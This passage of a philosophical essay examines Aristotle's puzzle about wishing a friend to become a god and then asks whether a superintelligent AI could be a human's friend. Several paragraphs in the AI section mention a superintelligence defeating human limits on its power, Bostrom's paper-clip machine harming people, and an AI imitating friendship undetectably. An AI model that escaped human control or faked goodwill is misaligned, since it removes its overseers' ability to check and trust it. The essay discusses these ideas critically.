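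This is not yet a contradiction, because I might knowingly wish for something that would leave me much worse off. To conclude that friends do not wish each other the greatest goods, Aristotle also needs the claim that nobody would wish to lose a good of his own for another person's benefit. He comes closest to making this claim in his answer, where he says that each person wishes good things for himself most of all.

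Aristotle is asking what friends wish, so the question makes sense even though nobody can turn his friend into a god. In III.2 he says that people can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, though they cannot choose them. His audience also knew stories in which a man became a god, as Heracles did.

Translators disagree about who loses a friend if the wish comes true. In the version Flannery quotes, "their friends will no longer be friends to them", so the people who made the wish lose their friends. In the translation used in the National Catholic Register's *Aristotle's Doubt and the Glory of Christian Friendship*, the friends who become gods lose us. The Greek allows both readings because its pronoun could refer to either side. The puzzle works better if the wisher loses, since a god needs no friends. That reading also fits Aristotle's answer, which mentions what people wish for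 themselves.

### Why the friend must stay human

Aristotle's main answer is that we wish a friend only human goods, because we wish them for his sake and he must remain the sort of being he is. Aristotle seems to reason that wishing someone good is pointless unless he is there to benefit. When I wish a sick friend health, I expect him to be the one who enjoys it. If the man I know would no longer exist once a god had taken his place, he could not benefit from any of the god's goods.

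On this answer, being a god may be a great good and still not be good for my friend. Aristotle draws this distinction in VIII.2, where he asks whether people love what is good or what is good for them. St. Thomas illustrates it with philosophy, which is good in itself but not for a man who lacks the necessities of life. He comments on the puzzle in a similar way, saying that a man wishes his friend the greatest goods as a human being, not as someone who has become a god.

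The myth of Heracles suggests an objection, because he is still Heracles after he becomes a god. If a person can survive becoming a god, he can apparently enjoy being one. Aristotle can reply that the friend must not only survive but also remain the same *sort* of being. A father wishes his baby to become a grown man, which is an enormous change, but the child stays human and growing up is good for human beings. If the child became a god, we could no longer judge what was good for him by asking what is good for a human being. This is probably what Aristotle means, but he does not explain why someone could not take on a new nature and be better off for it.

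In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.12 (1245b), Aristotle appears to allow that someone could wish a friend to become a god. He is discussing whether we would rather have our friends with us or have them do well somewhere else, and he suggests that Heracles' mother would have chosen for her son to be a god rather than stay with her and serve Eurystheus, the king who set his labours. She would be giving up his company for his good, and Aristotle does not object that a god would no longer be the son she loved. This is only an illustration, and the alternative is servitude, not an ordinary human life. But it shows that Aristotle could treat the wish as a loving one.

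### What each person wishes for himself

Aristotle adds that perhaps a friend does not wish his friend even all the human goods. This fits awkwardly with his solution to the puzzle, that we wish our friends well for their own sakes, because it seems to let our own interests decide how well we wish them. A man who hoped his friend would not rise too high, so as not to lose him, would be treating him much as he treats wine he hopes to drink.

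St. Thomas takes the remark as a second, separate solution. It is unreasonable, he says, to expect a man to wish his friend goods that would make him lose that friend, who is himself a great good. He also widens the question to whether we wish our friends to be gods, kings or the most virtuous of men, Aristotle's three examples of people too far above us. He does not say why he needs two solutions, but the wider question suggests a reason. The requirement that a friend stay human does not rule out wishing him to be a king, since a king is still human.

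The two solutions rule out different wishes:

| What the wisher imagines | Does the friend stay human? | Does the wisher lose him? |
|---|---|---|
| The friend becomes a god | No | Yes |
| Both of them become gods | No | Not through any gap between them |
| The friend becomes a king | Yes | Yes, if the gap is wide enough |
| The friend becomes much the better man | Yes | Yes, if the gap is wide enough |

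Aristotle does not discuss two friends becoming gods together, but Greek myth has a close case in Polydeuces, who shared his immortality with his brother Castor. A man who cared only about keeping his friend could happily wish for them both to become gods. Aristotle's main answer would still count against this wish, because neither man would remain the sort of being he is.

St. Thomas's solution is uncomfortable when the good in question is virtue, since it allows a man to hope that his friend will not become too good. A virtue friend loves the other for his character, and St. Thomas himself says, commenting on VIII.8, that good men keep their friends from doing wrong. It would be strange to guard a friend's character and also hope that it did not improve much. In IX.12 Aristotle says that good people become better through their friendship, by correcting each other. As long as they improve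 together, no gap opens between them. If one falls behind, he would naturally wish to catch up.

The essay *Friendship in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* explains the remark differently. If I wished my friend every one of the greatest human goods, I would be wishing him some that I would not get myself, which would be silly if I am also a friend to myself. This explanation fits the wording better than St. Thomas's, because Aristotle has already excluded divinity when he says "perhaps not all" and so appears to be talking about the human goods that are left. But it works only for goods that two people cannot both have, such as an office only one man can hold. My friend's health or wisdom does not reduce mine. So if the essay is right, the remark sets a small extra limit on generosity and does not affect the main answer.

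Aristotle's account of self-love in IX.8 makes the remark less selfish, but also less useful for solving the puzzle. He says there that the good man loves himself most, and that what he most wants for himself is to act nobly. He gives up money, honours and offices for his friends, and will die for them if he has to. He may even leave a noble deed for his friend to do. Someone prepared to die for a friend could presumably bear to lose his company, so self-love would not stop a good man from wishing his friend a throne or, if it were good for the friend, from wishing him to be a god. Aristotle's main answer therefore has to solve the puzzle without help from the remark about self-love.

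### Having everything as someone else

That answer gets some support from IX.4 (1166a19–23), where Aristotle argues that a good man treats his friend as he treats himself, because a friend is another self. A good man wishes himself well, but Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have everything on condition of becoming someone else. He adds that god has the good even now, apparently meaning that if it did not matter who had the good, we would have nothing left to wish for. People want good things for themselves as the people they are. If a friend is another self, we should want good things for him as the person he is.

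In IX.4 Aristotle discusses becoming a different individual, and in VIII.7 becoming a different sort of being. He may have thought that a man who became a god would do both. In both places he sets the condition, in similar words, that the person remain whatever he is. However, editors suspect that a few words in the IX.4 sentence do not belong there, so the comparison should not rest on exact phrasing.

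Aristotle goes on in IX.4 to say that the part of us that thinks seems to be what each person is, or is most of all. In X.7 he calls a life of contemplation, led by this divine part, higher than a merely human one. He still recommends it, because it would be strange for someone to choose another being's life over his own. Our attachment to being ourselves, which in IX.4 was a reason not to want everything a god has, is in X.7 a reason to live as much like a god as we can. Flannery asks whether Aristotle wants human beings simply to accept their distance from the divine or to become as much like it as possible. Flannery thinks Aristotle held the second view, as Plato and Plotinus did.

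The two passages are compatible if becoming more like a god differs from becoming one. Aristotle's contemplative man is still human, and in X.8 he still needs food and a healthy body. A friend can wish him that life without wishing that he cease to exist. But the man would then depend less on his friends, because Aristotle says in X.7 that a wise man can contemplate alone, and can do so better the wiser he is. He would not drop his friends altogether, since Aristotle allows that he would perhaps do better still with people to work with.

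In *Aristotle's discovery of the human*, Nichols (2023) finds a similar balance throughout the *Nicomachean Ethics*. She argues that piety makes people aware that they are akin to the divine but can never fully grasp it, which encourages them to excel while keeping them from excess. In *Mary P. Nichols*, a review of the book, Colmo (2024) reports that she also thinks different things are fitting for gods and for human beings. She holds that nobody can simply give us goodness or happiness, because we have to make our goodness our own. She writes this about earlier books of the *Ethics*, but it suggests another reason to doubt that becoming a god would be good for a friend. If he became one because someone wished it, his new goodness would not be his own work.

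It also helps explain why Aristotle brings human nature into a question about friendship. Nussbaum (2012) observes in *Aristotle on human nature and the foundations of ethics* that Aristotle repeatedly mentions human nature in connection with ethics. In VIII.7 he needs it because nobody could say which goods would be good for a friend without some idea of what a friend is.

The National Catholic Register article takes the passage to show an unknowing pagan longing for the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became man. It presents Aristotle's claims as individually true but contradictory together. Christians have an answer that Aristotle lacked, because on Aquinas's account of charity God can raise a human being to friendship with himself. But the longing is hard to find in Aristotle's text, where he answers the puzzle in two sentences and moves on.

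### Losing a friend by his improvement

In Aristotle's other examples in VIII.7, the two people were too unequal from the start, but the puzzle begins with two friends. One rises too far above the other for the friendship to continue, and it ends even though neither has done anything wrong. How long they had been friends does not matter, because the limit depends on how far apart they are now. Yet the change is supposed to be the best thing that could happen to the one who rose. Flannery concludes more generally that as rational beings become more divine, they become less capable of friendship with mere human beings.

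This can also happen without anyone becoming a god, as it does to the boyhood friends in IX.3. Aristotle thinks the abler man there should remember how close they were, rather than treat the other as though they had never been friends. Just as we do more for friends than for strangers, he thinks, we owe something to former friends for the sake of the past, unless extreme wickedness caused the break.

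So a man who rises beyond the limit may have obligations that someone who was always beyond it does not. A king would owe something to a beggar who was once his friend that he does not owe to a beggar he has never met. Aristotle does not say whether a man who became a god would still have such obligations. But if it is absurd to imagine the gods returning deposits, it may be just as absurd to imagine one of them meeting an obligation to a former friend.

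## Whether a superintelligent AI would stand beyond the limit

In Aristotle's puzzle a human being turns into a god. Some writers on AI think that human beings may build something as far above them as a god would be. A superintelligent AI would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, a definition similar to the one that Sparrow (2023) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. No such system exists. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) calls today's systems "deeply inconstant" because they understand morality well but do not reliably act on it.

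Nobody seems to have applied the limit in VIII.7 to superintelligent AI. Writers on AI and friendship mostly ask whether a machine can care about a person, while writers on superintelligence mostly ask whether people could control it or survive it. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) comes closest among Aristotelian works. It doubts that man and machine can be true friends, because they differ in category, and argues that perfect friendship might be possible only with a virtuous machine that could wish someone well for his own sake. But it bases this doubt on Aristotle's remarks about likeness and lifeless things, not on how unequal the two are.

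Applying the limit to a superintelligent AI means assuming that intellectual ability is among the differences Aristotle covers with "anything else", that a machine can take part in *philia*, and that its superiority would resemble a god's more than a king's. Neither Aristotle nor the writers on AI say any of this, so any conclusion about such a system drawn from VIII.7 is an inference.

### The case for placing it beyond the limit

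A superintelligent AI would surpass the wisest people in nearly everything they are wise about. If fools cannot be friends with the wise, as VIII.7 suggests, then presumably no one, however wise, could be friends with the AI.

Power would probably come with the ability. Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" among writers on the subject that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power. They expect such a system partly because an "intelligence explosion" is possible. If people can build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, it may be able to build one slightly more intelligent again, and so on, perhaps too fast for anybody to interrupt. Each step would be small, like the removal of one grain from the heap in the sorites paradox. Every system might be close enough to the one before it to be its friend, but the last would still be far beyond the people who built the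 first.

Humans would also have little to give back to such a system, just as they have nothing that Aristotle's god needs. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar possibility for what they call artificial persons, AI systems with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Such a system could copy itself easily, last indefinitely, and need computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. They cite Aristotle's remark in the *Politics* that gods do not need to live in the city, and ask whether this could also be true of artificial persons. The systems they have in mind have roughly ordinary human abilities, and a superintelligent AI would presumably need us even less.

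Unlike Aristotle's god, a superintelligent AI would need electricity, chips and someone to repair it. It would depend on humans for these things, and the two sides could trade, until it could provide for itself.

A shared life would be difficult too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect artificial persons to differ greatly from us in how they perceive, think, imagine and relate to the passage of time. Aristotle cites a proverb about friends eating salt together. A being that could hold thousands of other conversations during one dinner would not be sharing the dinner in the sense he meant.

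Husband and wife are one of the unequal pairs with which VIII.7 begins. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) asks whether the law should let people marry superintelligent companions, and argues against it even granting that the superintelligence is reliable. Marriage creates mutual obligations, joins families, and makes each partner vulnerable to the other. Cheong regards a relationship that depends on a company's policy and on continued payments as a subscription. Aristotle's limit suggests the further objection that a system far above its human partner would hardly be vulnerable to that partner.

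### Why greater ability might not settle it

Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, which Aristotle does not equate with goodness. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to reach whatever goal one has set. He thinks it praiseworthy when the goal is noble and mere villainy when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and virtue. Sparrow retells Bostrom's best-known example, in which people build an AI to manufacture paper clips and it uses the people as raw material. That machine is extremely clever in Aristotle's sense but has no virtue.

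A superintelligent AI that was not good would fit VIII.7 awkwardly. Aristotle's word for "the wisest" there is related to theoretical wisdom, which he grants in VI.7 to Thales and Anaxagoras, although people said they did not know what was good for themselves. So the AI could be among the wisest without being good. But the gods are Aristotle's plainest case because they are superior in all good things. The AI would lack that superiority, and any decent person would surpass it in the good that matters most to friends.

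The argument from virtue shows only that ability alone would not put a system beyond the limit, as the gods are. It does not show that a person and the paper-clip machine would be friends. On the likelier reading of VIII.6, a good man does not befriend someone more powerful unless that person is also better than he is, and the same would presumably apply to a powerful machine. If friendship with the paper-clip machine failed, the reason would be its character, and friendship with a system of better character might be possible.

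People would also have made the system. Sparrow mentions that the roboticist Hans Moravec calls the AIs that may descend from ours our "mind children". If the phrase is apt, a superintelligent AI, however far it surpassed its makers, would owe them something like the debt that Aristotle thinks no son can repay, so each side would be superior in one respect. Such an AI would be a real case of what Aristotle only imagines in IX.7, a craftsman's work that comes to life.

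The comparison with parents is only partly convincing. In VIII.12 parents love their children as parts of themselves, whereas a company that trains a system in order to sell it has a different motive. The makers would also be a small group, and everyone else would be related to the system only through the writing it had learned from. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a system trained on so much human writing is probably better placed to reason about our standpoint than we are to reason about its own. In an ordinary family, the parents understand more at first. Aristotle also does not say that a debt for existence can sustain a friendship however unequal the two become, and he does not suggest that Heracles' mother could have kept her divine son as a friend.

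A better argument that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be beyond the limit comes from friendships that people already accept. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, point to friendships between people with intellectual disabilities, some of them severe, and people without them. They hold that these friendships are real, valuable and good for both sides despite being radically unequal. Anyone who rejects human–AI friendship because of inequality has to explain why inequality matters more in that case. Munn and Weijers also cite an argument that dogs can be our friends on Aristotle's own conception. In their view, a friendship needs only a clear majority of rewarding interactions and positive intentions on both sides. They think philosophers rely too much on virtue friendship, a standard that would leave most people without friends.

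Aristotle could reply that the friends in these examples are unequal in some abilities but share a great deal, including a human life, whereas a god surpasses us in everything. This is a fair answer about the gods, but it is less helpful for his other cases, because in VIII.7 he seems to treat a wide gap in one respect as enough to rule out friendship. If so, Munn and Weijers's examples seem to count against him.

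Their second argument is that AI in the near future will plausibly be at least our equal in knowledge, speed of learning and understanding of emotions, so inequality is at most a temporary objection. That is a good reply to someone who thinks machines are beneath us, but it is less useful here, because a system that overtakes us need not stop at equality, and VIII.7 is about what happens when one party keeps rising. Munn and Weijers (2025), in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, again reject the objection that such friendships are bad because they are unequal.

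It is easier to imagine people and a superintelligent AI sharing activities than sharing a life. In IX.12 Aristotle says that some friends drink or play dice together, while others exercise, hunt or study philosophy. A superintelligent AI could discuss philosophy with us or play a game at our level, just as an uncle might play draughts with a small nephew, and both might enjoy it. But by the standard of *Eudemian Ethics* VII.4 the uncle and nephew are not friends, and adult friends, like the pair in IX.3, need to enjoy the same things. Whether we and the AI could share activities as friends therefore depends on whether it would value the activity itself or only our enjoyment of it.

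### Whether the system could bear goodwill

A superintelligent AI can be too far above us for friendship only if it is the sort of thing that could be a friend. If it cannot wish anyone well, it fails Aristotle's definition of a friend, regardless of how far above us it is.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues that it is reasonable to regard robots as our virtue friends, and that even people who disagree should accept that robots can fill other friendship roles and complement virtue friendships between humans. In *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, Klingsheim (2025) reports the central argument that reciprocal behaviour is enough for friendship. On this view, we do not investigate people's inner lives when they call themselves friends and act accordingly, so demanding proof of inner attitudes from an AI would hold it to a stricter standard.

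In an earlier post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher lists equality among four popular requirements for Aristotelian friendship, along with shared values and honesty. As he words it, the condition concerns what the participants *perceive*, so a robot need not match a person in ability if each regards the other as an equal. On Danaher's approach, the robot's behaviour would be our evidence that it does. A superintelligent AI could then presumably meet the condition by treating people as its equals, as a tactful professor treats a student.

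Aristotle would probably not accept this, because in VIII.7 the distance itself ends the friendship. On that view, a king who behaved towards beggars as if he were one of them would still be too far above them to be their friend.

Klingsheim replies to Danaher that friendly behaviour is evidence of friendship but does not constitute it. In her example, Ala calls Pia his friend and acts like one, but only because her high status secures his own. He is at best a worse friend than he would be if he cared about Pia for her own sake. Klingsheim notes that Sven Nyholm makes a similar point in *Humans and Robots* (2020). She also denies that the standard is stricter for machines. We know that humans can have friendly attitudes and that a person without them usually gives himself away eventually, but we also know that current AI systems behave in a friendly way without having such attitudes, so their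 behaviour is much weaker evidence. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* (Prvulovich 2025) similarly objects that what we know about how AI works undercuts Danaher's appeal to performance.

If Klingsheim is right, greater intelligence would make the evidence of an AI's goodwill even weaker. A system that understood people better than any human does could presumably imitate a friend without being detected. Aristotle requires friends to recognise each other's goodwill, so a system that wished us well might still not be our friend, because we could not tell that it did. Munn and Weijers think we could be more confident of an AI friend's intentions than of a human's, because someone would have programmed them. But people also programmed the paper-clip machine in Bostrom's example, and they did not foresee what its goal would lead it to do.

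*It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (Ryland, 2021) takes a position between Danaher's and Klingsheim's. It starts from the standard Aristotelian view and argues that friendship comes in degrees, and that some degree of friendship between humans and social robots is theoretically possible now. Klingsheim says that Ryland builds her case on the idea that AI systems have a sort of goodwill because people program them to help. Aristotle does allow for degrees in political friendship, which he thinks shrinks under bad governments without quite disappearing. But even a small degree of friendship requires some goodwill, and being made to help people does not seem to be enough for goodwill, since a handrail is made to help people too. *Can humans be friends with social robots?* (Hornsby, 2025), a doctoral thesis that also starts from Aristotle, concludes that existing robots fail the conditions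 of mutual love and mutual recognition. Hornsby calls some of our relationships with them "quasi-friendships", which look like friendships but are not.

Aristotle is stricter here than some other ancient traditions. Islam (2026), in *The Illusion of Friendship*, notes that on an Epicurean view a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases well-being, and that reciprocity may not be strictly necessary. Confucian ethics gives unequal ties, such as parent and child, moral weight of their own and judges goodwill by conduct. Danaher's appeal to behaviour would fit better with Confucian ethics than with Aristotle. Islam (2026) still denies that current generative AI can be a true friend, because it lacks consciousness, intention and accountability.

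Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept that a chatbot does not care about its user, but they argue that the user cannot be a friend to the chatbot either. A friend wants the other to flourish for the other's own sake, and on their view software, unlike humans and other animals, has no good of its own. This is very close to Aristotle's point that nobody can sensibly wish wine well. A superintelligent AI system would be in the same position if it had no good of its own.

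Lott and Hasselberger discuss existing systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that an AI could in principle have its own conception of the good without feeling anything. A friend could wish such a system success in its aims. Aristotle leaves some room for this idea, because in VIII.5 he says that loving resembles a feeling but friendship resembles a settled state, and that mutual love involves choice. He would hardly have imagined choice without any feeling, though.

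Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that developers would most likely have to build this capacity in deliberately, and that it would not require more than ordinary human ability. If they are right, a superintelligent AI without the capacity could no more be a friend than a bottle of wine could, while an AI of modest intelligence that had it might be one.

### An AI with an owner

Klingsheim argues that if an AI could care about people, the inequality might be reversed, with the human as the superior. Anyone capable of genuine, autonomous care is either a person or very like one, so whoever buys and uses such a being owns a slave. Companies will keep making AI systems to sell for the foreseeable future, so any AI capable of friendship would be a slave. Friendship between a slave and an owner is badly compromised, if it is possible at all.

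Klingsheim illustrates this with Anya, who buys an AI called Em for company. They grow fond of each other, but Anya decides to sell Em because she wants a new car. The sale looks sinister because Em has the capacities that friendship requires. Klingsheim adds that companies have commercial reasons to design systems that "hook" people at the expense of their other relationships, and a person who did that would be a bad friend. She reports that Nyholm calls friendship between master and slave "inherently ethically problematic", and she thinks it also deprives both sides of some of what makes friendship worth having. She presents her conclusions as supported rather than proved.

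In VIII.11 Aristotle calls a slave a living tool, and in *Politics* I.4 he imagines tools that do their own work, saying that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Klingsheim worries that the self-moving shuttle might itself turn out to be a slave. Aristotle thinks a master can be friends with his slave as a human being. An AI could never be a human being, but Aristotle's reason is that the slave can share in law and agreement, and an artificial person with a sense of justice could apparently do that too. By this reasoning, Anya could be friends with Em as a person but not as her property, and selling Em would treat her as property.

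Weijers (2025) argues in *Captive friends* that an AI's inability to leave its user does not prevent a friendship but can be bad for the user, the AI and society. Klingsheim's argument does not separate the question of whether such a friendship is possible from the question of whether the inability to leave is harmful. Weijers proposes that the law should require AI systems to be able to end such relationships.

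Klingsheim's argument is weakest when the AI is superintelligent. If the authorities Sparrow cites are right that nobody could limit such a system's power, a company might legally own it as a slave but have no control over it, and the system would in practice be the master.

### A kind master

Sparrow argues that goodwill would not make such a master acceptable. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky the computers may keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI want to make it friendly, but Sparrow objects that we would still be pets even if our owner were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it *can* interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it does. The dominated party may live comfortably but is not free, because everything it does depends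 on someone else's permission.

Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good. He answers that people subject to a power are free only if they can contest it and, in the end, check it, and we could not check a superintelligent AI. Even if it would never want to harm us, it still could. Its designers might try to make it unable to want this, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could do so, and he is unsure whether the result would really be an agent. This last doubt also matters for friendship, since Aristotle's friends wish each other well because of what they see in each other, and an AI that had to wish us well might not be responding to anything in us.

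Sparrow is writing about freedom, and Aristotle's good king shows how much that differs from friendship. The king has a friendship with his subjects, though perhaps nobody can check his power. Sparrow could accept that the king is kind and still call his subjects unfree.

Both arguments concern what inequality does to the weaker side. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye, and Sparrow says we could not have "a relationship of equals" with a superintelligence. He expects that people would pander to it, as pets try to please whoever feeds them. Aristotle's flatterer does the same, and under a master this powerful it would be hard to tell whether people were acting out of love or to protect themselves.

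In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes that developers give an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity, so that its understanding of love deepens as it grows more intelligent. People would not need to love the system in return. He means companionate love, which close friends and family members have for each other, and compassionate love, which responds to distress or need, rather than romantic love. Psychologists have found that people across cultures regard trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love, and that they find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person without being invested in her well-being for her own sake. This investment is nearly what Aristotle defines as goodwill in VIII.2.

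Prinzing wants the AI to love all people equally, because people often do harm for the sake of those they love more. Someone who loves two friends equally will not ruin one to please the other when they quarrel, and he expects the same of the AI. His proposal does not make the AI and humans equal, or require humans to love it back. The AI would therefore love people as their superior, without the equality that Aristotle thinks friends need.

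Prinzing's proposal conflicts with Aristotle in two ways. The system would probably love people far more than they loved it, as benefactors do in IX.7, and this would reverse the rule of proportional affection. Prinzing would also have it love the leader of al-Qaeda as much as anyone else, though it would not serve his aims. Aristotle says in IX.3 that only what is good is lovable, so he could accept goodwill towards a wicked man but not equal love for his character.

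Aristotle also says that nobody can have a full friendship with many people (VIII.6), because one cannot live with many people and divide oneself among them (IX.10). A machine that can run many copies of itself could perhaps do that. But then it is unclear whether a person's friend would be the whole system or the copy that talks to him, particularly if such copies could merge again, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suppose.

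### Rough equality as a condition of justice

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see the loss of equality as a threat to justice, and they do not discuss friendship. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people have reason to live under principles of justice only in certain circumstances. These include having powers similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest" and resources scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Artificial persons would be able to cooperate on fair terms, but they might not need to, because they could copy themselves and would not share human vulnerabilities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether such persons would be roughly equal to us in Rawls's sense.

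This is nearly the reverse of St. Thomas's reading of VIII.7, in which a wide gap should ruin friendship but leave justice intact. For Rawls, justice too needs some equality at the start. Aristotle and Rawls conflict partly because Aristotle is thinking mainly of how a judge should distribute goods, while Rawls is asking why the stronger claimant should accept a judge at all. Rawls's question arises in Antisthenes' fable, where the hares can easily say what would be fair but the lions have no reason to listen.

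Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that any being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good is free and equal as a person, whatever its other abilities. They do not conclude that a gap in power would cancel anyone's rights, but they think society would owe different things to humans and to artificial persons, and that this will require a new political philosophy. Humans and a superintelligent AI of this kind could therefore be equal in status and enormously unequal in power. Aristotle does not have the idea of equal status between all persons, although the test of law and agreement in VIII.11 comes near it. Equal status would not be enough for friendship under VIII.7, since a king and a beggar both pass that test.

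### What each reading would leave possible

The two readings of VIII.7 have different consequences for such a system, and each consequence also depends on whether the system can bear goodwill.

| The superintelligent AI | If a great gap ends all friendship | If a bond can survive the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot bear goodwill | No friendship, because nothing is returned | No mutual friendship, though people might love it |
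| Bears goodwill and stands as far above us as a god | No friendship of any kind, even for use | It cares for people and they honour it, but they are not friends |
| Bears goodwill and is superior in only some respects | Friendship if the gap is narrow enough for proportional affection | Friendship on the same condition |

On the strict reading, a system in the middle row could still do us a great deal of good. It might cure diseases, and it could treat people justly in Aristotle's sense by giving each what he deserves. People could be grateful to it, but they could not have even the sort of friendship with it that business partners have. This is an odd result, because they would probably rely on the system every day. A strict reader would have to say that they were using its services, or living under its care, without any kind of friendship with it.

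On Flannery's reading, the same system would resemble the good king or the god who benefits human beings. People would owe it what Aristotle says we owe gods and parents, which is to do what we can, but they could not expect its company as a friend. Prinzing hopes for roughly this kind of relationship, and Sparrow's objection applies to it in full, since a benefactor's friendship does not limit the benefactor's power.

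The model of unreturned love for a god fits an AI badly, though the literature on robots contains similar ideas. Lott and Hasselberger report that Nancy Jecker defends "e-friendship", a one-way affection for a machine that does not like us back, and that Kate Darling compares our ties to robots with our unequal ties to pets. But in Segev's account, the philosopher devotes himself to a god because the god is the best thing there is. A superintelligent AI without goodwill or virtue would be only the cleverest thing, and Aristotle gives no reason to revere something for cleverness alone.

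A system in the last row might improve until it no longer belonged there, and a friendship with it could then end as the boyhood friendship in IX.3 does. The AI would then owe its former friends some consideration for the sake of the past, if it could have obligations at all.
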